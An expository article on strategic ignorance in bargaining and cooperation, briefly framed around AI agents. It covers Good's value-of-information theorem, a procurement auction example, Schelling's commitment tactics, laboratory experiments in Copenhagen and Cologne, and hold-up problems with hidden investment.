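# Strategic ignorance for AI agents in bargaining and cooperation

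## What is strategic ignorance, and how can information harm the one who has it?

Strategic ignorance means declining free, useful information because others will respond more favorably to a player who they know lacks it. Economists have studied it since the 1950s, mainly in bargaining, investment and auctions. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that negotiate, buy or cooperate on someone's behalf, because designers can decide what these agents read, store and delete.

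More information is provably better than less for someone acting alone. But it can leave them worse off when other people adjust their behavior to what they think that person knows. Explaining how requires a few terms from game theory.

In economics, a game is any situation in which each party's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a full plan of play, including how to respond to anything the player might learn. A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others are doing, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. An encyclopedia entry, *Game Theory*, splits equilibrium into two requirements: each player acts optimally given its beliefs about the others' choices, and those beliefs are correct. The second requirement matters here because it rules out outcomes that depend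 on one side misjudging what the other will do. A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, made so that others will act on it. It is credible if the others believe it because the player would be unable or unwilling to act otherwise.

### Why free information cannot hurt someone acting alone

In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson described a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which is possible only in fine weather. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts the example. In a version with invented numbers, the photographer gains 10 from the trip if the weather is fine, loses 6 if it rains, and gets 0 by staying home. Fine weather and rain are equally likely. Without a forecast, the trip brings 2 on average, so the photographer goes. With a free and accurate forecast, the photographer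 goes only if the day will be fine, and gets 5 on average. The value of information is the change in a player's expected payoff from learning something, which here is 3. A forecast too vague to change the decision would be worth 0.

It could not be worth less than 0. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note of 1967, and the argument, which Torsell sets out, is short. Let j number the available acts and k the possible results of a free observation. Write f(j, k) for the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff of act j once k is known. Someone who acts without looking has to settle on a single act for all the results, and so expects

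maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because the person who looks can still plan to choose the same act for every result. It is larger unless one act is best whatever the observation turns up. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published. Leonard Savage made the same point in 1954, and Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes his remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation."

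A related result covers the choice between two sources of information. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the statistician attain any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. In the modern version, given in QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every decision maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well with one signal as with another if and only if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second. The reasoning resembles Savage's, because someone with the better signal can always add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one.

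These results have exceptions even for a person alone. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will revise their beliefs correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. Wheeler argues that Good's principle can also fail for people who express their uncertainty as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Both exceptions concern how a person handles evidence. Strategic ignorance arises even among players who reason flawlessly, because a rival may act differently depending on what a player knows, whereas Sunday's weather doesn't depend on whether the photographer has read the forecast.

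### A company that gains by refusing to read

Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, give an example in which a government agency wants to buy internet connectivity through an auction with two bidders. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, E or F, with equal probability. It lacks the expertise to tell which, but it can publish a report on its operations from which the bidders could work out the answer. One bidder is a small company that would serve only this agency. It can invest in advance in the technology for E or for F, which lets it deliver that solution cheaply and bid low, or it can skip the investment and bid high. The other is a large company with many other clients. It will not invest in a bespoke solution and only chooses between a high bid and a low one.

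In each cell below, the small company's payoff comes first and the large company's second.

| Small company | Agency needs E, large company bids high | Agency needs E, large company bids low | Agency needs F, large company bids high | Agency needs F, large company bids low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

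The agency gets 1 if the small company invests in the right solution and the large company bids low, and 0 otherwise.

If both companies read the report, the small company does best by investing in the solution the agency needs, whatever its rival bids. The large company's best reply to that investment is a low bid, so the two companies and the agency each get 1.

Now suppose the large company can see that the small one has not read the report. Against a high bid, the small company would get 1.5 on average by investing blindly and 2 by not investing. Against a low bid, it would get −0.5 on average by investing and 0 by not investing. It will therefore not invest. The large company knows this and bids high, which is its best reply to a rival that has not invested. Each company gets 2, and the agency gets nothing.

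The same payoffs show what happens if the small company conceals what it has done:

| What the small company does | Small company | Large company | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report, as its rival expects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Openly refuses to read it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses in secret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Openly refuses, then reads it in secret | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Good's theorem still holds in this game if the large company's bid is fixed. Reading the report then raises the small company's payoff by 1, from 0 to 1 against a low bid and from 2 to 3 against a high bid. But a large company that expects an informed rival bids low instead of high, which lowers the small company's payoff by 2. Being known to have read the report therefore changes the small company's payoff by 1 − 2 = −1.

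### When refusing pays

Refusing to read the report helps the small company only if the large company notices. If the small company quietly leaves the report unread, the large company still assumes the small company has read it and bids low. The small company doesn't know which solution to invest in, so its best choice is not to invest. It ends up with 0, instead of the 1 it would have had by reading the report.

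The refusal must also be irrevocable. Once the large company has settled on a high bid, the small company could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by reading the report, which would leave the large company with 0. Unless something prevents the small company from looking later, the large company will expect it to look and will bid low, and both will get 1 again. Taneva and Wiseman therefore assume that refusals are public and binding. They note that without this assumption, a player could never do better by refusing than by looking, just as a lone decision maker could not. They suggest that in practice the small company could prepare and submit its bid before the report comes out, or immediately after. The large company can see an early bid, and the small company cannot improve that bid by reading the report later.

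Even a public and binding refusal helps only if it changes the other side's best reply and that change is worth more than the lost knowledge. In the procurement game, the changed bid is worth 2 to the small company and the report is worth 1. If the large company had planned to bid high anyway, or if the report had been worth 3, refusing it would have been a mistake. In most dealings, at least one of these conditions will probably fail.

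The small company could not get the same result by reading the report and promising to disregard it. Savage's remark still applies, since the company is free to ignore what it has read, but nobody would believe the promise. Once the company knows which solution the agency needs, it earns 1 more by investing in that solution than by not investing, whatever the large company bids. If it doesn't have the information, it doesn't need to make the promise.

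An example by the economist Martin Osborne, retold by Wheeler, shows this problem. Two players face two equally likely states of the world, and neither knows which is the true one. Player 2 has a safe action that is best on average, Player 1's best reply is to cooperate, and each gets 2. Now suppose Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this. In each state, Player 2 has an action that beats the safe one, whatever Player 1 does. That action would leave Player 1 with nothing if he cooperated, so he chooses an option that guarantees him 1. Player 2 then gets at most 1.5 instead of 2. She would return to the safe action if she could convince Player 1 that she would take it.

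Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that claims of harmful information compare the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are put in a single larger game, and one player gets more precise information while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The procurement game is consistent with this, because when the small company openly refuses the report, its rival learns of the refusal, so the rival's information changes too. Neyman's result suggests that a player is harmed by others knowing it is informed, rather than by the information itself. Proving ignorance therefore matters as much to strategic ignorance as being ignorant, and whether an AI agent could prove it is a separate, hard question.

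### Who pays for the gain

Both companies do better when the small one refuses the report, but the agency loses the low bids and the bespoke solution it wanted, even though the companies have made no agreement with each other. In Osborne's example, by contrast, Player 2's ignorance raises Player 1's payoff from 1 to 2, and there is no third party to lose. An ignorant player's gain therefore doesn't show that ignorance is good overall, which depends on where the gain comes from. Much of Taneva and Wiseman's paper is about how someone in the agency's position should design a report that its readers may refuse.

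Taneva and Wiseman's closest real-world example is the U.S. Forest Service's timber auctions, where bidders may inspect designated parts of a tract before bidding. Large forest-product companies keep inspectors on staff, so one more inspection costs them almost nothing, but they can still choose not to inspect. Taneva and Wiseman also mention a less innocent case with some of the same features, the licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. By their account, executives and regulators refused to hear detailed results from ongoing clinical trials so that they could plausibly deny knowledge later. If that is right, patients were the ones who stood to be harmed.

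### Other reasons for not knowing

People decline information for many reasons, and the literature does not use its terms consistently. We can distinguish strategic ignorance from most other kinds of refusal by asking whether the refusal would still be worthwhile if nobody else could ever find out about it.

Rational ignorance passes that test, so it differs from strategic ignorance. The economist Anthony Downs used the term in 1957 for people who stay uninformed because learning takes more effort or money than it is likely to be worth. The standard example is a voter who does not study the candidates' programs because one vote is so unlikely to decide the election. This reason for ignorance disappears when information is free and effortless to absorb, and the report in the procurement game was free from the start.

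Avoiding painful news also passes the test, because it protects a person's peace of mind whether or not a rival or partner notices. Some authors still call it strategic ignorance. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*, Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2026) offered people in India information on the average loss of life expectancy from air pollution in their district, and let them decline it. People were more willing to face such news when they believed they could do something about it, according to *strategic ignorance*, a University of Zurich summary of the research.

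*Strategic Information Asceticism*, a 2026 preprint, describes a closer relative of strategic ignorance, in which decision makers forgo information because others might exploit it once it exists. In the paper's example, Apple tightly limited outside market testing before the first iPhone to avoid prompting a response from competitors, and product quality suffered. Here too, the decision depends on how other players would react. But Apple limited testing because it might tip off rivals, while the small company in the procurement game has nothing to leak, since its rival is free to read the same report. The small company wants to avoid being known to be informed.

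In the examples so far, a player declines to learn a fact about the world. Strategic ignorance can also mean declining to learn what an opponent has done. This matters in games where a leader commits to a move first and a follower sees the move and makes its best reply. Suppose a market has room for only one of two firms. The firm that visibly enters first can expect the other to stay out. If the second firm is known not to be watching, the first can no longer count on that, so it loses the advantage of moving first. Taneva and Wiseman distinguish this kind of ignorance from the kind they study and trace research on it to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

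Learning more about the facts may leave a player less sure of what its opponent will do. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, found this in global games, a class of models in which players act on imperfect information about shared economic conditions. The better informed of two players can earn less than the poorly informed one, even though the game has only one equilibrium. The better informed player has little or no uncertainty about the economic conditions but may be less certain about the rival.

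## What did Schelling argue, and do experiments bear it out?

Much of the thinking about strategic ignorance starts with the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling asked how two people split the gains from a deal they both want. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and its owner would sell for anything above $12,000. These figures are their reservation prices, the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. The $8,000 between them is the surplus, the total gain that the price will divide. Each side would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so the situation alone doesn't determine the price. Schelling thought that tactics often do, and he was most interested in tactics that involve openly and permanently giving up some freedom of choice.

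Most of the essay is about commitment in general. Ignorance comes up in only a few passages, and it works differently enough to need separate treatment.

### Binding oneself

In Schelling's version of the house sale, the buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows that the house is worth $20,000 to him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. If the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it, she can only sell for $16,000 or keep the house.

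The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach or has a strong reason to refuse, such as protecting a reputation for never renegotiating.

A buyer can also send an agent with limited authority. If a board of directors has authorized its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, a seller who knows this gains nothing by holding out for more. Schelling saw the same tactic in politics and labor disputes. American diplomats can hold a firm position if legislation bars them from making concessions and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. Union leaders can stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less than they first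 demanded.

None of these negotiators needs to be ignorant. The agent may know exactly what the house is worth to the directors and what the seller would accept, but lack permission to act on that knowledge. Limited authority is therefore a form of commitment but not of strategic ignorance. One of Schelling's examples falls between the two. Two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one would like to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives are not authorized even to take notice of other goods, the threat has to wait for another occasion.

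Binding oneself can also go wrong if both sides commit to incompatible prices at once, or if one side insists on more than the other can give. Schelling observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making such commitments, and that most available methods are ambiguous or unreliable.

### Being out of reach

Schelling's first argument about ignorance concerns offers sent by letter. He imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the two sides know each other's reservation prices and talk face to face, whoever speaks first wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. An offer sent by letter binds the sender when they sign it, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Two letters can therefore cross in the mail and leave both sides bound to prices that do not match.

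A bargainer who cannot receive mail may then have an advantage, as long as the other side knows it. No letter can deter this bargainer from making a firm demand, so the other side has to hold back to prevent a stalemate. The same is true of someone who does not understand the ceremony that makes the other side's offers final.

A radio that transmits but cannot receive would have a similar effect. Suppose two hikers need to meet, and each would rather the other did the walking. One announces that she is staying on the hilltop and that her receiver is broken. The other may have good reasons why she should come down, but he can't tell her, so he walks. This works only if her transmitter still works, because he has to know where to go.

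Schelling's other argument is that threats, too, have to reach their target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom without a way to contact the victim's friends or relatives. He suggested that a law requiring the immediate confinement of everyone who might pay could make kidnapping unprofitable, though he admitted that such a law might be impractical. Rotating police officers or pairing them at random protects them from threats and makes them harder to bribe.

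The target of a threat can gain by cutting off communication, even if the motive is obvious, because a threatener who would suffer from carrying out the threat has no reason to make it if it cannot change the target's behavior. But the target has to be out of reach before the threatener becomes committed, since after that the threatener will carry out the threat anyway. Schelling thought that real ignorance, stubbornness or disbelief might work better than a pretense because it is more convincing. If it fails to convince the threatener, who then makes the commitment, both sides lose.

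Schelling included the essay as a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and added that madmen and small children often cannot be controlled by threats. He also wrote, more generally, that ignorance can be an advantage "if it is recognized and taken into account by an opponent" (quoted in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011). The small company in the procurement example had to meet this condition by refusing the agency's report in public.

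The book had a large influence on game theory. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could guarantee themselves by cooperating. The usual alternative reduced a game to a single simultaneous choice of strategies, which tended to hide who knew what and when. Schelling's examples depended on those details. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built much of the later theory, both credited him with showing how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

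### Dividing ten units

The hiker on the hilltop has two advantages in the radio example. She can't hear the other hiker's demand, and she can still announce her own. A small game separates these advantages. Two players, A and B, divide 10 units. A demands a whole number *a*, and then B demands a whole number *b*. If *a* + *b* is at most 10, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing.

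Suppose first that B sees A's demand. His best reply is to ask for whatever is left, 10 − *a*. A expects this, so she can demand 9, and B will accept 1. She may even demand 10, since B then gets nothing whatever he does and has no reason to spoil the deal. In this version, A is the leader and B the follower.

Now suppose A knows that B will not see her demand. B still moves second, but his demand cannot depend on hers, so they might as well be choosing at the same time. Demands of 6 and 4 are then an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. A player who asked for more would push the total over 10 and get nothing, and one who asked for less would get less. The same is true of every other pair that adds up to 10, such as 5 and 5 or 2 and 8.

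B's ignorance takes away A's power to dictate the split, but it doesn't by itself get B a larger share. If both players expect A to ask for 9, B can still do no better than ask for 1.

Which split they choose then depends on what each expects of the other. Schelling argued that people look for a focal point, an outcome that stands out from the rest. Myerson explains that anything in a game's setting or history that draws both players' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and therefore to play it. An equal split is an obvious candidate, but if A has always taken 9 in the past, that split could become the focal point instead.

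Without a clear focal point, the players may fail to agree at all. In one equilibrium, each independently demands 4 two-thirds of the time and 6 one-third of the time. Both then demand 6 one time in nine, and the deal fails. Each player gets 4 units on average, which B still prefers to getting 1. Together they lose an average of 2 of the 10 units through failed deals and unclaimed shares.

The table compares ignorance with commitment in the same game. In every row, A knows B's position before she makes her demand.

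| B's position | A's demand | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| B sees A's demand and can reply freely | 9 or 10 | 1 or 0 |
| B cannot see A's demand | Depends on what she expects B to demand | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| B sees A's demand but has bound himself to take no less than 8 | 2 | 8 |
| B has announced a final demand of 8 and cannot hear A's | 2 | 8 |

Only the last two rows guarantee B a large share, and in both he has made a commitment. In the last row, being deaf helps him by preventing A from committing first. But if A fixes her demand at 9 before she learns that B will not look, B's refusal to look can only hurt him, since he may ask for 5 and get nothing.

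### When the responder can only accept or refuse

B can claim a share in the ten-unit game because he makes a demand of his own. Many people who face a demand can't make one in return. For example, a regulator who suspects a factory of polluting too much may have to choose between shutting it down and letting it run, without knowing exactly how much it emits.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) analyzes this kind of situation. A claimant demands an amount *x* of a pie of size 1, and *x* can be greater than 1. A responder sees only a noisy signal *s*, which tends to be higher when the demand is higher. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets *x* and the responder gets 1 − *x*, which is negative if *x* is greater than 1. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

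Poor eyesight doesn't help the responder in this game. In every equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, the claimant demands exactly the whole pie, so the responder gets 0 and is indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the best of these equilibria, the responder accepts if the signal is below some cutoff *s*\* and refuses if it is above.

There must be some refusals, because a claimant who expected the responder to accept every time would demand more than the pie. To see why the claimant doesn't ask for slightly less than the whole pie to reduce the risk, let *F*(*s*\*|*x*) be the probability that the signal comes in below the cutoff when the demand is *x*. The claimant expects *x* · *F*(*s*\*|*x*) and chooses *x* to make this as large as possible. For a demand of 1 to be the best choice, the cutoff has to satisfy

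*F*(*s*\*|1) + *F*ₓ(*s*\*|1) = 0,

where *F*ₓ is the rate at which the chance of acceptance changes as the demand rises. The first term is what the claimant gains by asking for slightly more. The second is negative and measures what the extra refusals cost. At this cutoff, the two cancel out.

The players reach a deal less often when there is more noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the size of the pie, the equation gives agreement only 38% of the time. Halving the standard deviation raises this to about 70%, and as the noise disappears, agreement becomes nearly certain. The claimant therefore loses when the responder sees the demand less clearly, but the responder gains nothing. Describing the demand in words doesn't help, because a claimant who had asked for too much would say the same thing.

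A responder who saw nothing would do no better. The chance of acceptance would not depend on the demand, so a claimant with any hope of acceptance would ask for as much as possible. The responder would then have to refuse, and both would get 0. Blindness can help in the ten-unit game because B also makes a demand, which limits what A can safely ask for. A responder who can only say yes or no sets no such limit.

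Wolitzky gets a result closer to Schelling's when the players take turns making claims. In the equilibria he considers most natural, a player does better when the opponent sees her demands more clearly and when she sees his less clearly. This is probably because the opponent can refuse her claim and make his own later. If she sees his claims badly, she will refuse more of them, so waiting is worth less to him and she can ask for more now. Wolitzky's example is a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear offers and whose chief executive, as everyone knows, is too busy to pay much attention to counteroffers.

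### Learning not to look

Theory does not settle which split two people will choose when one cannot see the other's demand, or whether anyone would think of refusing to look. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested both questions with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Each pair divided 100 points under the rules of the ten-unit game. Participants kept the role of A or B for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each.

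B chose whether to see A's demand in every treatment except a benchmark, in which B always saw it. In the main treatment, which had 72 participants, A learned of B's choice before making the demand. In a second treatment, A did not learn of it until the round was over. In a third, B chose only after A had made the demand.

When A could see whether B chose to look, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look in the first round. The share rose steadily to more than 85% by the end and averaged 70.7%. When A could not see the choice, refusing had no strategic value, because a B player who looks can always do at least as well as one who doesn't. Only 18.2% refused in that case, and 11.2% refused when they decided after A had moved. Most people recognized from the start that looking was useful when A had to make the demand without knowing their decision, but they took much longer to see that looking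 could hurt them when A knew of it beforehand.

The table gives average demands and earnings in points, grouped by what B did and whether A knew of it when making the demand.

| Situation | A's demand | B's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, B always looks | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| B refuses to look, and A knows | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B looks, and A knows | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
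| B refuses to look, and A does not know | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B looks, and A does not know | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Equal division was a very strong focal point. When B openly refused to look, A demanded exactly 50 in about 90% of cases, and B did in 88%. When B refused without A's knowledge, A still demanded about 60, B asked for about half, and so many deals failed that both earned less than 25 points. B earned about 25 points more when A knew of the refusal.

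B players who looked earned much more than the 1 point at most that they would have earned against purely selfish opponents who expected selfish replies. In practice, A players asked for far less than 99, partly because large demands were risky. In the benchmark treatment, 70% of B players who faced a demand of 80 asked for more than the 20 points that were left, which gave both players nothing. The threat of angry refusals already protected B, so B had less to gain from refusing to look. This may be one reason people were slow to discover that strategy.

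The rows of the table don't measure that gain cleanly, because the B players who refused were not a random group and mostly refused in later rounds. Comparing whole treatments is safer. In the main treatment, B players averaged about 42 points and A players about 46, counting everyone, whether they looked or not. In the benchmark treatment, B players averaged 34.6 and A players 48.9. The option to refuse therefore raised B's earnings by about 7 points and lowered A's by about 3. More than half of B's gain came from points that were wasted in the benchmark treatment, and the rest came from A.

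Poulsen and Roos also found that the more a B player had earned by refusing to look in earlier rounds, the more likely that player was to refuse again. They found some evidence that people also came to understand the game better over time, apart from what they had earned. Learning may be slower in more complicated settings. In an earlier experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, participants played the role of firms choosing how much to produce, and many kept waiting to see what their rival did even though moving early was always better.

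### Do people punish someone who chooses not to know?

B's ignorance in the Copenhagen experiment was about the other player's move. A negotiator may also avoid learning how a proposal would affect the other side, which can look callous. Conrads and Irlenbusch studied this with 592 participants in Cologne, each of whom played once.

A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder accepted or refused it. If the responder refused, both got nothing. Option A always paid the proposer more than option B. In half the cases, option A also paid the responder more. In the other half, it paid the proposer €6 and the responder only €1, while option B would have paid them nearly equal amounts. The responder always knew which case applied. The treatments varied whether the proposer knew, and whether the proposer could choose to know.

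The following figures show how many responders were willing to accept the €1 offer.

| What the proposer knew, and why | Responders who accepted |
|---|---|
| Informed automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Kept uninformed by the experimenters | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to find out and succeeded, when half of attempts failed | 8 of 20 (40%) |
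| Uninformed, either by choice or because the attempt failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Responder was not told whether the proposer knew | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Imposed ignorance helped the proposer. When the experimenters kept proposers ignorant, nearly all of them offered option A and nearly all responders accepted. This supports Schelling's general claim, but the mechanism differs from the one in his essay. A selfish responder would take €1 over nothing whatever the proposer knew. The ignorance mattered because people refuse offers they consider mean, and they don't blame a proposer who could not have known. The evidence is also fairly weak, because with 16 responders in each group, the difference between 94% and 69% is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.077 on a one-sided test).

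Responders accepted the €1 offer in 58% of cases when the proposer had chosen not to know, compared with 94% when the ignorance was imposed. They therefore seemed to punish deliberate ignorance, but less severely than they punished a proposer who had looked and made the same offer. Acceptance in that case was 40%, but the groups were too small to establish a difference between 40% and 58%. Conrads and Irlenbusch also asked the 35 responders whose proposers had looked whether they would have accepted the €1 offer if the proposer had not. Twenty-one said yes, while only 14 had accepted the actual offer. The difference was statistically significant, although the 21 answers were hypothetical.

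Uninformed proposers did better when an attempt to find out could fail, because responders couldn't tell whether a proposer had refused to look or had been unlucky. In that case, responders accepted 68% of the €1 offers from uninformed proposers.

About a quarter of proposers chose ignorance when responders would learn of their choice, but only 12% did when responders would not. This suggests that at least some were thinking of the responder's reaction, even if others wanted an excuse in their own eyes. It is less clear whether choosing ignorance earned proposers more money. When interests conflicted, a proposer who hadn't looked and offered option A could expect only 58% of €6, or about €3.50. A proposer who looked could offer option B instead, which responders almost always accepted and which Conrads and Irlenbusch describe as only slightly worse for the proposer. If option B paid more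 than €3.50, looking and then being fair was the better strategy. Deliberate ignorance was mainly useful to someone who intended to offer option A regardless. Just over half of the proposers who chose not to look said they would have offered option A even if they had known it was bad for the responder, but only 9% of those who looked and found that interests conflicted did offer it.

### Refusing to learn which game it is

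Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, let both players stay ignorant of the payoffs. Each of the three settings had two possible games. In one setting, the players had common interests in both games. In another, their interests conflicted in both. The third had one game of each type. The players saw both games, and each decided whether to learn, at no cost, which one they were about to play. Before playing, each found out what the other had decided.

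As in Osborne's example, cooperating may be safer with a partner who doesn't know which game it is and so cannot tailor an action to it. Kandel and colleagues found that participants recognized that forgoing information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that their tendency to forgo it was consistent with rational play.

Players chose ignorance here, as they did in Copenhagen, but their partners had less reason to resent it. In Cologne, a proposer who avoided the facts could take the larger payoff and leave the responder with €1. A player who gives up information to make cooperation safe is offering the partner something. This difference may explain why partners responded to chosen ignorance with suspicion in one experiment and cooperation in the other, though nobody has compared the two under the same rules.

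### Ignorance that does not help

Other experiments, reviewed by Conrads and Irlenbusch, give mixed evidence on whether being uninformed helps. In 1960, Siegel and Fouraker had buyers who knew both sides' payoffs bargain with sellers who knew only their own. The sellers tended to do better, perhaps because they held out for more without realizing how much they were asking, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 1975 experiment by Hamner and Harnett pointed the same way. In 1982, however, Roth and Murnighan found that being uninformed can be a disadvantage, since negotiators made lower offers to opponents they knew were unaware of the size of the pie.

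In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Kessler, Huang and Niederle found a similar pattern in a variation on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. As they removed information, offers became less generous, and participants became more likely to accept unfair ones. Someone who doesn't know the total being divided can't easily tell that an offer is unfair, so making one is less risky. This kind of ignorance weakens the threat of refusal that protected B players in Copenhagen, whereas asking for too much becomes riskier for a player who knows the other side won't see the demand.

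Information can also damage a negotiation without giving either side an advantage. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Loewenstein and Moore, 2004) reports a bargaining experiment in which the researchers controlled what information the two sides exchanged. When the information was open to several interpretations, the sides' expectations about the outcome moved further apart and they took longer to settle. This runs counter to the common assumption that sharing evidence helps people settle a legal dispute by bringing their expectations closer together. Loewenstein and Moore attribute the result to people's tendency to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor.

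The ignorance in that experiment was not strategic, because nobody gained by being known to lack the evidence. The harm came from how people interpreted what they learned, and two people who reasoned without bias would have avoided it. When the shared information had only one obvious meaning, it brought the two sides' expectations closer together and they settled faster.

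## When does not knowing make the other side willing to rely on you?

The money in the Copenhagen and Cologne experiments was already there to divide, but in ordinary business someone often has to spend money or do a favor first. People hold back if they expect the other side to take advantage of them afterwards, and then both sides lose. They may hold back less if the other side will not know enough to take advantage of them.

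### Investing where a partner can see it

Suppose a factory can buy a component from only one supplier. The component is worth 4 to the factory now, but would be worth 10 if the factory first spent 3 on adapting its machines. The investment would produce a net gain of 3, but the supplier names a take-it-or-leave-it price only after the factory has invested. A supplier who can see the adapted machines will ask for 10, leaving the factory with a loss of 3. The factory foresees this and doesn't invest, so the supplier sells the component for 4, and together they gain 4 instead of 7.

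Economists call this hold-up, where a party invests too little because it expects its partner to take the returns in later bargaining. The setup comes from Krähmer's *The Hold-Up Problem with Flexible Unobservable Investments* (2024), but the figures do not.

Hiding the machines makes the factory willing to invest only some of the time. If the supplier thought the factory had not invested, it would charge 4, and the factory could gain 3 by investing in secret. But the supplier can work this out too. If it expects the investment, it charges 10, and the factory is better off not investing. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The factory invests 40% of the time, so the supplier earns 4 on average whether it asks for 4 or 10. The supplier asks for 10 half the time, so a factory that invests spends 3 for an even chance of gaining 6.

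The factory now sometimes invests, but the supplier still averages 4 and the factory still averages 0. Investment adds a net 3 in 40% of cases, or 1.2 on average. Failed sales cancel that gain. In 30% of cases, the supplier asks for 10 from a factory that has not invested, and the failed sale loses 4, which is also 1.2 on average.

### Offers that keep coming

Those sales fail because the supplier can name a price only once. In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, Gul (2001) lets the seller keep making offers. If the factory turns down the first price, the supplier will suspect that it has not invested and will try a lower one. A factory that has invested can therefore wait for the price to fall, and one that has not can still buy at the lower price. Gul proves that if the time between offers is short enough, the buyer invests efficiently and the seller takes all the surplus.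 In the example, the factory would almost always invest but earn about 0, while the supplier would earn close to 7.

The result depends on how quickly offers follow one another. In *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016) find that with a single offer, hiding the investment is no better than showing it. Hiding it eliminates the underinvestment when offers come rapidly, but some of the waste remains when each new offer takes significant time.

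The whole gain goes to the supplier, the uninformed party. It earns 7 instead of 4 because it doesn't know whether the factory has invested and can't stop itself from later offering a lower price. If it could commit to a single final offer after the investment, it would earn only 4. Schelling's bargainers profited from such commitments, but they were dividing a surplus that already existed.

Akçay and colleagues also find that when the buyer and the seller can both invest in secret, they don't miss trades that would benefit both, provided they expect to trade under the best rule available given their beliefs. Bargaining often misses such trades when each side has private information about its own valuation. Here, though, nobody would invest to reach a valuation at which they then expected not to trade, so the valuations that cause the problem never occur. Either the buyer invests the right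 amount and gets the item, or the seller does and keeps it.

### Making a modest investment believable

In the factory example, even a single offer can be enough if each further increase in the chance of success costs more than the last. Suppose the factory chooses a probability *f* that its adaptation will work, at a cost of 3*f* + ½κ*f*², where κ measures how steeply the cost of each further increase rises. When κ is 0, this is the original example, and the factory averages 0. Krähmer's formulas give the following results for other values of κ.

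| κ | Chance that the adaptation works | How often the supplier asks for 10 | Factory's average gain | Supplier's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 40% | 17% | 0.4 | 4 |
| 7.5 | 40% | Never | 0.6 | 4 |

In the last row, the factory invests exactly the efficient amount and hold-up disappears. The factory is better off when investing costs more, because the supplier will charge the low price of 4 only if it believes the adaptation has at most a 40% chance of working. When improvement is cheap, the factory would respond to a low price by raising that chance as far as it could, so the supplier won't charge one. Higher costs make it believable that the factory has stopped at 40%.

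Another approach is to give the supplier partial information. In the original example, the supplier's ignorance sometimes leads it to charge 4 to a factory that has invested, which makes investing worthwhile. It also sometimes leads the supplier to charge 10 to a factory that has not invested, which only loses sales. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, show that partial information can keep the first effect and remove the second.

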